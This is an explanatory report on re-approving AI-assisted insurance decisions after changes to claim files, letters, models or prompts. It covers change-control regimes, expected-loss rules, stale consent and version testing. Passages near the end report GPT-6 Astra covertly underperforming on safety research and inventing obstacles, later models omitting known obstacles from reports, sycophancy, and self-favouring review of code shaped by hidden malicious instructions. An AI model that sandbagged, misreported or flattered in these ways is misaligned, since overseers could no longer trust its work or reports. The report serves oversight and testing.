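| Method | Engineers run it on 50 past estimates from the shop; it must read the total, the vehicle and the account number correctly every time; they then switch it on for that shop only |
| Impact | The main danger is a misread total; the officer still sees the original estimate next to the draft, and the $5,000 limit stays in place |

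If the assistant misreads two totals, the engineers can't switch it on under the plan. They have to fix the problem and test again, or ask the committee. The plan doesn't cover forms in Spanish, however well the assistant reads them.

A system that makes errors on 6% of estimates still has about a 5% chance of getting 50 in a row right, so passing the test can't rule out an error rate of nearly 6%. The plan is acceptable mainly because an officer still checks each draft. For payments that no officer sees, the committee should demand a much longer test.

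A plan for changes can also fail to cover their effects on other systems. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's supplier recalibrates it under a plan agreed in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward system was tested with the old estimates, so it may now raise the alarm too late for some patients, even though nobody has changed it. An impact assessment should therefore list every system that uses the changed system's output.

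### Notice before and after a change

FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for use by federal agencies, relies mainly on notification. Under its *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the company that runs a service sorts its own significant changes into four classes.

| Class | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, added capacity, updated firewall rules | Keep a record; no notice |
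| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing agency data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects agency data in a new way, such as training on it | Give notice of initial plans at least 30 business days before starting and of final plans at least 10 business days before; report within 5 business days after finishing, and again within 5 business days after verifying the result |
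| Certification class change | Moving the whole service to another certification class | Obtain a new assessment |

Under FedRAMP, even a transformative change doesn't normally need permission. Each agency gets about six weeks' notice to decide whether to keep using the service. That works if someone at the agency reads the notices and the agency can realistically leave. If a company is under a corrective action plan, FedRAMP can insist on approving its changes in advance.

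An emergency exception allows a company to make any significant change immediately during an incident, provided that it sends the notices and completes the assessment afterwards. Without this exception, it might have to leave a known security hole open for six weeks.

Companies have been able to adopt these rules since 4 July 2026. The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027 for services that are already certified, with grace periods after that.

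The two AI examples in the table are useful for writing an internal policy because they differ in what happens to the data. A new model within an approved service is adaptive, while training on customer data is transformative, even if an engineer can set it up in an afternoon.

The order of the questions is less helpful. A company first checks whether the change alters its certification class and then whether it is routine. If it is routine, the company can stop before checking whether it alters the service's risk profile, because that question comes up only in the later test for transformative changes. The "remember me" option could pass as one of the "normal fixes and improvements" that count as routine, without anyone having to consider stolen tokens. An organisation that borrows these classes should ask about risk first.

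Companies also have a reason to choose the lighter class, since it saves them six weeks. FedRAMP requires them to keep records of how they classified each change and to explain the class in every notice. The insurer could also have someone outside the engineering team check a sample of the changes that engineers called routine.

### A rule based on expected loss

These regimes govern products and services. A claims officer's consent to a single payment needs a simpler rule, because the software may have to apply it dozens of times a day. The insurer can compare the cost of another review with the loss that it might prevent. Let p be the chance that the change has made the approved decision wrong, L the loss if the decision goes ahead anyway, and c the cost of a review. The software should ask again if

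p × L > c

Suppose a review takes an officer ten minutes and costs $6, and a wrong payment costs $5,000. A claimant adds a photograph to the file after the officer has approved the payment. If past cases suggest a 0.2% chance that a late photograph makes the decision wrong, the expected loss is 0.2% × $5,000 = $10, which is more than $6, so the software sends the payment back to the officer for another review. If a clerk corrects a spelling mistake instead, and the chance is 0.01%, the expected loss is $0.50, so the software logs the change and pays. The expected loss equals the cost of a review when the chance of a wrong decision is $6 ÷ $5,000, or 0.12%.

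The loss, L, should be what the insurer expects to lose after trying to recover the money. If it usually recovers 80% of a mistaken payment, L is $1,000 and the expected loss from the late photograph is $2, so a log entry is enough. The cost of a review should include the delay to the claimant as well as the officer's time.

A change to the system affects many decisions at once, so the insurer has to add up the losses. If an update to the payment adapter made one payment in 10,000 go wrong, the expected loss per payment would again be $0.50, too little to justify ten minutes of an officer's time. At 400 payments a day, the expected loss would be $200 a day, and a committee review costing $2,000 would pay for itself if it prevented ten days of these errors.

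Estimating p is difficult because people are bad at telling a chance of 0.2% from one of 0.01%, yet these lead to opposite answers. The insurer can estimate p by having officers recheck a random sample of payments after each kind of change. If n rechecks all find the decision still correct, the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. To show that a kind of change falls below the 0.12% threshold, the insurer would need about 2,500 rechecks without an error. At 40 a day and $6 each, this would take about three months and cost $15,000. That may be worth doing for a change that occurs every day. For rare changes, the insurer will have to rely on judgement, and asking for approval again is safer until it knows more.

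Some changes should stop the payment regardless of the calculation, such as a new estimate that raises the amount above what the officer may approve alone. The payment should also stop where a law or contract requires a new approval. Harm to people is hard to express as L. For example, wrongly refusing a claim might save the insurer money but leave someone without a car to get to work.

Fraud is another problem, because the rule treats p as a stable frequency. A fraudster who learns that the insurer logs new phone numbers without checking them can change the phone number first, then answer the insurer's call to confirm a new bank account. Even if 9,999 in 10,000 changes to contact details are harmless, such a change deserves a check whenever a change of bank account follows within a few weeks.

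### The cost of asking too often

If the insurer's officers give 400 approvals a day and the software sends 10% of them back, the 40 reviews take 6.7 hours at ten minutes each, which is most of one officer's working day. They cost $240 a day, so to break even they have to prevent one $5,000 mistake about every 21 working days.

This assumes that officers read the fortieth request as carefully as the first, which evidence from AI agents gives some reason to doubt. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of the agent's permission prompts. Anthropic had a reason to draw attention to this figure, because it was introducing an automatic approval mode to replace many of those prompts. A high acceptance rate also doesn't prove carelessness, because if 99 prompts in 100 are harmless, someone who reads them all carefully should accept 99%.

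Another Anthropic study, from February 2026, looked at how people's habits change as they use the same agent more. New users let it run with all its actions approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

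That may be a sensible way to supervise a programmer's assistant, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code. It doesn't suit payments that the insurer can't cancel. Someone still has to approve those beforehand, so the insurer has to keep the number of requests low enough for officers to read them.

An acceptance rate can't show whether they do. A better measure is the share of wrong requests that officers catch. The insurer can find this by occasionally inserting a test request with a deliberate error, such as an account number that doesn't match the claim form, and making sure that the software never pays it. If officers catch a share d of the errors, a review prevents only that share of the loss, and the rule becomes

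p × d × L > c

For the late photograph, p × L was $10. If officers catch 60% of errors, the review prevents an expected loss of $6, which barely covers its cost. If they catch 50%, it prevents an expected loss of $5, and the insurer loses money by requesting the review.

It would be a mistake to respond by dropping reviews across the board, because the catch rate itself probably depends on how many requests the officers get. Suppose that 10 of the 40 changed approvals each carry an expected loss of $10, and the other 30 carry $0.50 each. The total is $115. The catch rates in this comparison are invented:

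| Policy | Catch rate | Loss prevented per day | Cost of reviews per day | Officers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 40 | 40% | $46 | $240 | 6.7 hours |
| Ask about the 10 riskiest | 80% | $80 | $60 | 1.7 hours |

With these figures, asking about fewer payments prevents more loss, but only if the officers become more careful. If their catch rate stayed at 40%, the ten reviews would prevent only $40 of loss at a cost of $60. The insurer should therefore run the test requests before and after it cuts the number of reviews.

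## Changes to the source material and the output text

An insurance claim file keeps changing after an officer has approved a payment. Repair shops revise their estimates, claimants send more photographs and clerks correct mistakes. A colleague or the assistant may also edit the decision letter before it goes out.

### New facts in the file

In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, a log records everything that happens to a claim. Programs can add entries but can't alter or delete them. The software compares each new entry with the list of facts and rules in the approval record. If an entry changes something on the list, the software marks the approval as stale and decides the case again under the current facts.

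Their $4,800 claim would go like this at the insurer, where amounts of $5,000 or more need a senior colleague:

| Event | On the list? | Approval | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves $4,800 | – | Current | The payment joins the queue |
| A clerk corrects the claimant's phone number | No | Current | None |
| The repair shop sends a new estimate of $7,200 | Yes | Stale | The software holds the payment and refers the claim to a senior colleague |
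| The shop withdraws the new estimate | Yes | Still stale | The payment waits for a new decision |

The amount is $4,800 again after the last event, but the approval stays stale because the log still contains the change. This also makes sense for the human officer, who approved a claim with one undisputed estimate. A shop has since reported $2,400 of extra damage and then withdrawn the report, and the officer may well want to know why before paying.

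The software can respond only to changes that reach the log. If the new estimate is still in a clerk's inbox at 6 p.m., the $4,800 goes out even though every part of the program has worked as intended. The $4,800 also goes out if the program that reads estimates misreads $7,200 as $4,800.

The list must also contain the facts themselves, not just a summary. Bhadane and colleagues illustrate this with an application to insure a commercial property. A program finds three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines, and an AI agent condenses them into "one material issue". A senior underwriter reviews all three and approves the policy. Before cover starts, an inspector reports a fourth. Because the record lists three exceptions, the software detects the change and stops the policy. If the record had contained only the agent's summary, the software would have had nothing to compare the fourth exception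 with. Their design therefore stores an agent's statements separately from the facts they describe.

Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, in which later events invalidated 15 approvals. The software identified all 15 and held 14 of the actions before they took effect. The remaining action had already gone out and needed a compensating action. Five of the 15 approvals were out of date. The researchers identified a more specific problem in the other ten, such as an approver without enough authority (three cases) or doubt about which version of a rule applied (three cases).

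These results show that the software follows its specification. Each script came with its expected outcome, and the replay used no language model. An ordinary check of the amount just before payment would also have caught the $7,200 claim. The replay therefore can't show how many bad payments the design would prevent at a real insurer.

### Keeping work that the change didn't affect

*Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) applies a similar rule to an agent's work as well as to its approval. An agent may work from an old copy of the facts if nothing its proposal depends on has changed since. If something has, a central service rejects the proposal and the agent starts again from current information. Under this rule, the insurer's assistant would have to write a new letter after the $7,200 estimate. Replacing one number in the old letter could leave other statements that are no longer true,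 such as that the car is worth repairing.

A system that starts again may not have to repeat every step. In one of Salas's test workflows, agents check a new supplier's legal identity and tax documents, and then the tax standard changes. The software must cancel and repeat the tax check but keep the result of the legal identity check.

*Matoi* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a program that refunds $73 to a customer and notifies an internal helpdesk. A new colour theme on the staff dashboard affects neither action, so the earlier analysis of what the program will do remains valid. If the refund drops to $50, the software has to work out the effect again, though the existing permission may still cover it. If the notification would go to an address that isn't permitted, the software refuses to send it.

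Reusing analysis in this way saves little computing. Wang found that it cut the total computing needed to handle a request by 3.49% in one programming language and 1.79% in another, compared with checking every rule again. The main reason to ignore unrelated events is to save people's time. In Bhadane and colleagues' test with irrelevant events, treating every change as relevant led to 74 fresh decisions, while the selective rule led to none. A computer can make 74 decisions in moments, but a claims officer spending ten minutes on each would need most of two working days. The insurer can therefore let its software repeat automated checks after any change to the file, and involve an officer only when a fact on the list has changed.

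### Three tests for an edit

Edits to the letter are harder to sort, because the officer approved the whole text. The insurer could end the approval after a change to any byte (roughly, any character), any change of meaning, or any change of effect. The tests give different answers:

| Change after approval | Any byte | Any change of meaning | Any change of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague removes a double space | Ask again | Carry on | Carry on |
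| The deadline for appeals goes from 30 days to 20 | Ask again | Ask again | Carry on, if the test covers only the payment |
| The payment request has a new account number | Ask again | Ask again | Ask again |
| The mailing list that receives a copy gains a member | Carry on | Carry on | Ask again |

Checking whether any byte has changed is the easiest test to run, because a program only has to compare two digests. Programmers use a similar test when they review each other's code. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an option that records the exact set of changes a reviewer approved. If that set changes, GitHub dismisses the approval as stale, and nobody can add the code to the protected version of the project until someone approves it again. This can happen even if the programmer hasn't touched the code, if a colleague adds a related change to the project.

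OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, a recommendation from an open-source security group, advises projects to turn on the setting that requires a new approval when code changes after it was approved. Otherwise an attacker could get approval for harmless code and add something dangerous just before it is merged into the project.

*Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes two related gaps that GitHub closed in June 2023. GitHub began dismissing approvals when the proposed change no longer branched from the same version of the project as it did at the review. It also stopped counting an approval of one proposal towards any other. The insurer needs an equivalent of the second rule, so that an officer's approval of a letter on one claim can't release the same standard letter on another.

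The drawback of this test is that it treats a missing comma the same as a new bank account. Gerrit, another code-review program, makes exceptions for kinds of edit that software can recognise with certainty, and the exceptions depend on what each approval was based on. By default, a reviewer's approval survives when a programmer moves the same change, with the same description, onto a newer version of the project. A pass from the automated tests doesn't survive the move, because it also depended on the surrounding code. If the programmer rewrites only the description, the test result stands but the reviewer's approval ends.

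Gerrit also handles refusals differently from approvals. If a reviewer gives the lowest score, the block carries over to every later version until that reviewer changes the score. The insurer should apply the same rule to refused letters, or someone could clear one by rewording a sentence.

#### Changes of meaning

A test for changes of meaning comes closest to what the officer cares about, but software is bad at applying it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, scored how much documents had changed after a model edited them. General measures of similarity, including a language model's verdict, explained at most 25% of the variation in scores from the paper's own more detailed comparison. In their example, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe alters only one character but ruins the dish. Changing 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms alters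 more of the text but leaves the amount of butter the same.

They solved this by writing a separate program for each of 52 kinds of document. The program for recipes, for instance, extracts the ingredients, quantities and steps, and compares those. The insurer could extract the amount, account, reasons for the decision and appeal deadline from each letter. Inserting the amount, account and deadline automatically from locked fields would be safer still, because nobody could alter them by editing the text.

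#### Changes of effect

The European payment rule is a test of effect, since a new amount or payee invalidates the authentication code. The rule is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which also requires that the payer know the amount and payee before agreeing and that payment companies protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering.

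The rule needs an exception when nobody knows the final amount in advance. For example, a customer may authenticate the payment for an online grocery order in the evening, but the shop may not weigh the vegetables until 4 a.m. According to the European Banking Authority, a card payment of this kind can go ahead if the final amount is no higher than the amount the customer agreed to. If it is higher, the customer's payment company must ask for authentication again or decline the payment. A banking federation had argued that increases within the customer's reasonable expectations should also be accepted, but the authority's answer does not allow them.

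A lower amount is harmless in this case because the approval protects the payer. A claims officer's approval also protects the claimant. Cutting an approved payment from $4,800 to $3,000 would wrong the claimant, so a decrease should end that approval too.

The law is looser when a payer approves a batch of payments, because the code is then specific to the total and the payees. As worded, this rule wouldn't prevent someone from swapping two claimants' amounts, since the total and the names would stay the same. An insurer that pays claims in batches should therefore bind each amount to its payee.

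These rules will stay in place for some time. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament plans to vote on 14 December on a package to replace the underlying directive. Even if the package passes, most of its provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

#### Combining the tests

The insurer can combine tests. It could end the approval whenever a locked field changes, let a program pass edits that affect only spacing, and send every other edit to the officer with the differences marked. Reading one marked sentence might take 30 seconds, compared with ten minutes for a full review. At the same hourly rate, that costs $0.30 instead of $6, so it is worth checking many edits that the insurer would otherwise only log.

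Approvers can also say in advance which changes they will accept. An officer might, for example, allow spelling corrections outside the locked fields until the letter goes out. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes software that lets users press "always allow" for actions within stated limits. In a test with 16 people, it compared this with the usual button, which covers everything a tool can do. Participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions when it came with limits and in 13.3% when it didn't. Their earlier choices then covered 41.9% of the agent's tool calls without another prompt. Before the test, 13 of the 16 had said they used "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts. The sample is small, but limits at least contain the damage when someone presses the button without thinking.

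### Who may call an edit trivial

If the assistant edits an approved letter, it could also report whether the edit matters. This would save the officer time, but there are two reasons not to rely on the assistant's report.

Models make changes that nobody asked for. Laban and colleagues gave 19 models documents such as ledgers and recipes, with pairs of instructions that should cancel out. For example, a model had to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them again. After 20 such edits, the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The best model's documents had already dropped to 96.8% similarity to the originals after two edits. These tasks are much harder than correcting a comma, and the three companies that made those models have since released stronger ones. But the errors were few and serious, and the models didn't flag them, so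 a short report from the same model would be a poor way to find them.

The other reason is that models judge their own work too kindly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models rated the correctness or risk of code and other actions. It compared the ratings a model gave in the conversation where it had just produced the work with those it gave the same work in a new conversation. In the new conversation, the ratings put a correct piece of code above a faulty one in about 99% of pairs. When the model wrote and rated the code in a single reply, the figure fell to 89%.

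The bias was stronger for bad work than for good. In one test, models read files containing hidden malicious instructions before writing code. They were five times as likely to approve the resulting code when it appeared as their own work. Letting them reason more didn't consistently help. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect, so the bias seems to come from seeing the work on its own side of the conversation. The study used models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may be less biased.

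A model in a new conversation is therefore a better checker, but it could still misjudge a subtle change of meaning, since a language model's verdicts matched Laban and colleagues' detailed comparison only moderately well. The insurer can let the model flag edits but not clear them. Only a person with authority over the approval, or a fixed rule written by such a person, should be able to clear an edit.

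People shouldn't approve their own edits either. GitHub has a setting that requires someone other than the person who made the latest change to approve it. Teams can use this instead of dismissing all earlier approvals, so they don't have to gather every reviewer again. GitHub warns that dismissing earlier approvals is safer if a team fears someone will slip new content into an approved change.

A rule that names the permitted judges can fail if the name later refers to different people. Gerrit lets a project keep approvals when a member of a certain group uploads the new version, but advises identifying the group by a permanent code. If the project uses the group's name and someone renames the group, other people could later take over the old name and inherit the exemption. The insurer would face the same problem if its rule named "senior claims staff" and a reorganisation gave that title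 to another team.

### The same text with a different effect

Suppose the officer approves a letter with a copy to the mailing list "motor-claims", which has six members, all employees. That afternoon, someone adds an outside repair firm to the list. The letter, the address and their digests are unchanged, but sending the letter would now disclose the claimant's details to another company.

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls this problem "stale consent". It can arise when a request leaves a detail for the computer to fill in later. An instruction to close every claim without a reply for 60 days will cover different claims tomorrow. Similarly, "attach the latest estimate" and a payment to the claimant's default account depend on which estimate is the latest and which account is the default when the program runs.

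The paper's remedy is a program called EffectGuard, which works in three steps:

1. It runs the action as a trial, without carrying it out, and lists the exact effects, such as the six people who would receive the letter.
2. It asks the user to approve those effects.
3. Immediately before the real action, it works out the effects again and proceeds only if the approved ones cover them all.

The researchers tested EffectGuard on 1,377 valid proposals from language models in four controlled domains. When users approved a tool call, a whole session or the values in a request, 7.8% of the proposals (about 107) had unsafe effects beyond those approved, compared with none under EffectGuard.

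Locking a snapshot, which means refusing to act if the recorded state has changed at all, also stopped every unsafe effect. However, it blocked some harmless actions, while EffectGuard blocked none. For instance, a locked snapshot would stop the letter if an employee had left the mailing list. Another method replaced names with exact values before asking for approval. This was possible in only 49.0% of cases, and it still failed when a default value or a pointer such as "latest" changed afterwards.

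The 7.8% depends on how often the lists and records changed in the tests and on the design of the tools, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in companies. Tools that accepted references for the computer to resolve later created many more opportunities for stale consent than tools that required exact values. An insurer can use this finding by making its payment tool accept only an account number and its mail tool accept only a list of individual addresses.

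EffectGuard's perfect score also has limits. A trial run can only reveal effects the software can predict, and four controlled domains can't represent all the systems a company connects to an agent. The program also treats a narrower effect as safe. If someone removed the claimant's lawyer from the recipients, fewer people would get the letter, but the claimant might miss the deadline to appeal.

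Some systems let software check what an action did instead of what a trial predicted. The program by Zhang and colleagues that caught the extra notification on the paid invoice makes this check before the database changes become permanent. They tested it on 12 business tasks, using 39 combinations of task and introduced fault and running each three times. The program rejected every faulty result and accepted all the correct ones.

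Checking effects one at a time can still miss a harmful combination. Suppose an officer lets the assistant copy a claim file to a shared folder, and later lets it give a repair shop access to that folder. Each step is acceptable alone, but together they disclose the claimant's medical details to the shop. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes tracking where data has been and showing the approver which harmful combination the next action would complete. People who used this display decided faster than people who had the same evidence as a log. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the study was too small to be sure of that difference.

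## Changes to the model or the prompt

The insurer itself stores the claim file and the letter, so it can log every edit to them. The model usually runs on a supplier's computers, and the supplier can change it without altering anything the insurer stores.

### How a model changes under an approved system

The change can come from either company:

- The supplier updates a moving version name. The insurer's software asks for a general name, and the supplier points that name at a newer model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months.
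- The supplier retires a version. Requests for it then fail, and the insurer has to choose another.
- Someone repeats a fine-tune, which is extra training on examples such as the insurer's own letters. Another year's letters produce a different model, even from the same starting point.
- Someone edits the settings. These include how much randomness the model uses in choosing words and how long it reasons before answering.
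- The supplier changes its safety filters, or the insurer's engineers rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every claim.

A model can change substantially while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

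### Pinning a version or following the latest

The insurer can pin a version by asking for one dated release, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of a general name that the supplier can switch to a newer release. It can then test a newer release before switching. But a pinned version keeps faults the supplier has since fixed, and it is available only until the supplier retires it.

OpenAI sets different notice periods for different classes of model and may shorten them for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets one notice period for all publicly released models.

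| Service | Kind of model | Minimum notice of retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for customers' software | Generally available | 6 months |
| OpenAI, for customers' software | Specialised variants and image models | 3 months |
| OpenAI, for customers' software | Preview | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, for customers' software | Publicly released | 60 days |

Notice can be shorter than the general rule suggests. OpenAI announced the retirement of its GPT-5 releases six months ahead, but gave only three months' notice for several dated releases of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which stop working on 14 January 2027. Staff who use the ChatGPT app may get less time. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, in 2026 the company removed GPT-4.5 from the app after 30 days' notice and o3 after 90 days' notice.

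The dates also depend on where the insurer buys access. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. The insurer should therefore record which company serves the model and check that company's dates.

Fine-tuned models are harder to replace. At OpenAI, they stop working when their base model shuts down, and existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. A customer with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it on 14 January and by then won't be able to train a replacement through the same service.

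Pinning is the better choice for anything that leads to a payment, because otherwise the risk committee's approval would extend to models that nobody at the insurer has tested. Following the latest version may suit a tool that helps staff search the company handbook, where the supplier's fixes matter more than stability. The insurer can also run the latest version on test cases for early warning of what it will have to adopt. The GPT-5 release dated August 2025 shuts down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, so a committee that pins should expect to consider a new version about once a year.

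#### A pinned version can still behave differently

Pinning a model's name keeps only the model the same, at best. The supplier can still change its filters, its hardware or the software that routes requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic report on three faults that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to the interface. One misrouted up to 16% of requests.

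*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on one dated release of GPT-4o and found a strong effect in all eight runs in May 2026 and none in the eight runs in June. This is a single small case. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also observed drift in a pinned model. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so an average of the two could have hidden the change.

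Abraham and Bucknall examined nine suppliers and found that none lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one used in the published safety tests. They propose that suppliers disclose changes to system prompts, filters, routing and similar components within a fixed period. No general rule requires this yet, so the insurer would have to negotiate for disclosure in its contract. The insurer should also check that the contract allows testing, since six of the nine suppliers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

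Therefore, even if the insurer pins the model, it still has to rerun 50 closed claims regularly, as the approval record requires. If the results shift while the model's name stays the same, the insurer should treat the model as a new version.

### What ordinary tests miss

A new version of a model can fail at tasks the old one handled even when its average score, a common basis for comparing versions, is higher. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports five updates of small open models in which average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems its predecessor had solved.

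In one of their examples, a teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. The old model correctly calculated $7,425 a week. The new one answered $2,925, the result of counting one weekday instead of five. An insurer's assistant could make the same kind of mistake when counting days of car hire.

These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so the rates for current commercial models may be much lower. The study also found that some losses were on questions the old model had been sure about, especially in programming. A test set made up only of difficult claims would therefore miss some losses, so it needs ordinary claims too.

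#### A different threshold

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty much newer models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using the official form, which rates papers from 1 to 4. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave 82% of the papers a 3 or 4, the ratings that favor acceptance. Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for 12%, and human reviewers did so for 31%.

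The two versions mostly agreed about which papers were better. On a further 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order, but the share of papers on the accept side of the line still differed by 44 percentage points. Running the same version twice moved only one paper across the line for each version. Telling both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't close the gap.

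Suppose the insurer's assistant scores each claim for signs of fraud, and the software refers every score of 3 or more to an investigator. A new version could rank the claims just as well but score them so differently that the software refers six times as many, or almost none. Guo concludes that people must validate any such threshold against human decisions for each version.

#### A fault that no test covers

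OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update from ChatGPT in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the updated model was too agreeable, validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

The update had done well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It later judged that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination.

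OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday, and changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The lesson for the insurer is to have experienced officers read drafts from a new version without a checklist, and to treat their unease as reason enough to delay the release, even if every score is good.

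#### The same work in different words

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI researchers had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. The blogger thezvi quotes the main result in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like work on improving AI capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

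According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the paired tasks in the test used technically identical code and differed only in their names, comments and documentation. The gap shrank to 0.75 points when the researchers excluded every attempt in which the model's written reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it hasn't established the cause.

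A test with only one wording would not have shown that the wording affected the score. The insurer can test the new version on pairs of claims that are identical except for a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a mention in one copy that the claimant has a lawyer. Comparing the results will show whether the new version reads the estimate less thoroughly in that copy.

Checking only whether letters are correct can also miss poor reporting. According to the GPT-6.2 safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. An assistant with this habit might draft a plausible letter without mentioning that it failed to open a photograph. The test set should include a few damaged files, and the insurer should check whether the assistant reports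 them.

#### Small edits to the prompt

The effects of a prompt edit are hard to predict, even though it looks safer than a new model because anyone can read it. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the character between examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points. *Safety-Flag* (2026) asked models whether to flag content, then swapped the letters that stood for the two answers. On one set of cases, the swap cut a small model's false alarms from 26% to 4% but raised the share of cases it missed from 6% to 46%.

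*Brittlebench* (2026) found that commercial frontier models are also sensitive to small changes in their input. In OpenAI's study of Astra, adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap between the two kinds of task by half. An engineer might well add such an instruction after the assistant makes a mistake.

The engineer also can't check an edit by running the new prompt several times and seeing the same answer. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models two similarly worded requests to choose 20 genes from the same data. Each request produced highly stable lists when repeated, but for some models the two requests' lists had very few genes in common. The requests differed slightly in emphasis, so wording alone may not explain all of the difference.

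The effect of a prompt edit also depends on the model. When Guo replaced a long system prompt with a single line, Opus 4.6 placed 57% of papers on the accept side, down from 82%, while all 24 ratings by Opus 5.5 stayed the same. The committee should therefore approve the model, prompt and settings as one combination and treat a change to any of them as a new version.

### How a new version can inherit the approval

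The committee doesn't have to repeat its whole review for each new version. It can agree on a test in advance, as part of a pre-agreed change plan, and let any version that passes inherit the system approval. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the rules. Before anyone sees the new version's answers, the committee chooses the cases, the marking rules, a list of severe errors, and the margin, which is the largest loss of accuracy it will accept.
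2. Run the old and new versions on the same closed claims.
3. Compare the answers claim by claim, and check the result against the margin.
4. Repeat the comparison for important groups of claims, and count the severe errors.
5. Do a shadow run, in which the new version drafts letters for live claims but nobody sends them.
6. Release the new version in stages, with the old one ready to take over.

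*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of cases and on a fresh set. The fixed set lets the insurer compare versions over the years. The fresh set guards against the possibility that engineers have adjusted the prompt to suit the fixed cases, perhaps without noticing. For a fine-tuned model, the insurer also has to exclude from the tests any claims it used in training.

#### The arithmetic of the comparison

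Suppose the committee uses 2,000 closed claims. The old version is right on 1,880 (94.0%) and the new one on 1,870 (93.5%). Claim by claim, the results are:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,830 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 80 |

The new version has lost 50 cases and gained 40, a difference of −10 in 2,000, or −0.5 percentage points. Another 2,000 claims would give a slightly different figure, so the committee needs a range. With n cases, b lost and c gained, the 95% interval is approximately

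(c − b) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

For these numbers, the interval runs from about −1.4 to +0.4 points. The new version passes only if every value in the interval is better than the worst loss the committee will accept. If the committee will accept a loss of up to 1 point, the new version fails, because the true loss could be 1.4 points. If the committee will accept up to 2 points, it passes.

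The interval includes zero, so failing the 1-point margin doesn't prove that the new version is worse. The committee could ask for more cases. If the proportions stayed the same, the new version would need about 6,900 cases to pass.

Pairing narrows the interval because the 1,830 claims that both versions got right and the 80 that both got wrong don't affect the difference. If the insurer had tested the two versions on separate sets of 2,000 claims, with the same scores, the interval would have run from about −2.0 to +1.0, at the edge of the 2-point margin. Pairing also saves work, because a program can find the claims on which the two drafts differ in substance, and officers need to mark only those to calculate the difference.

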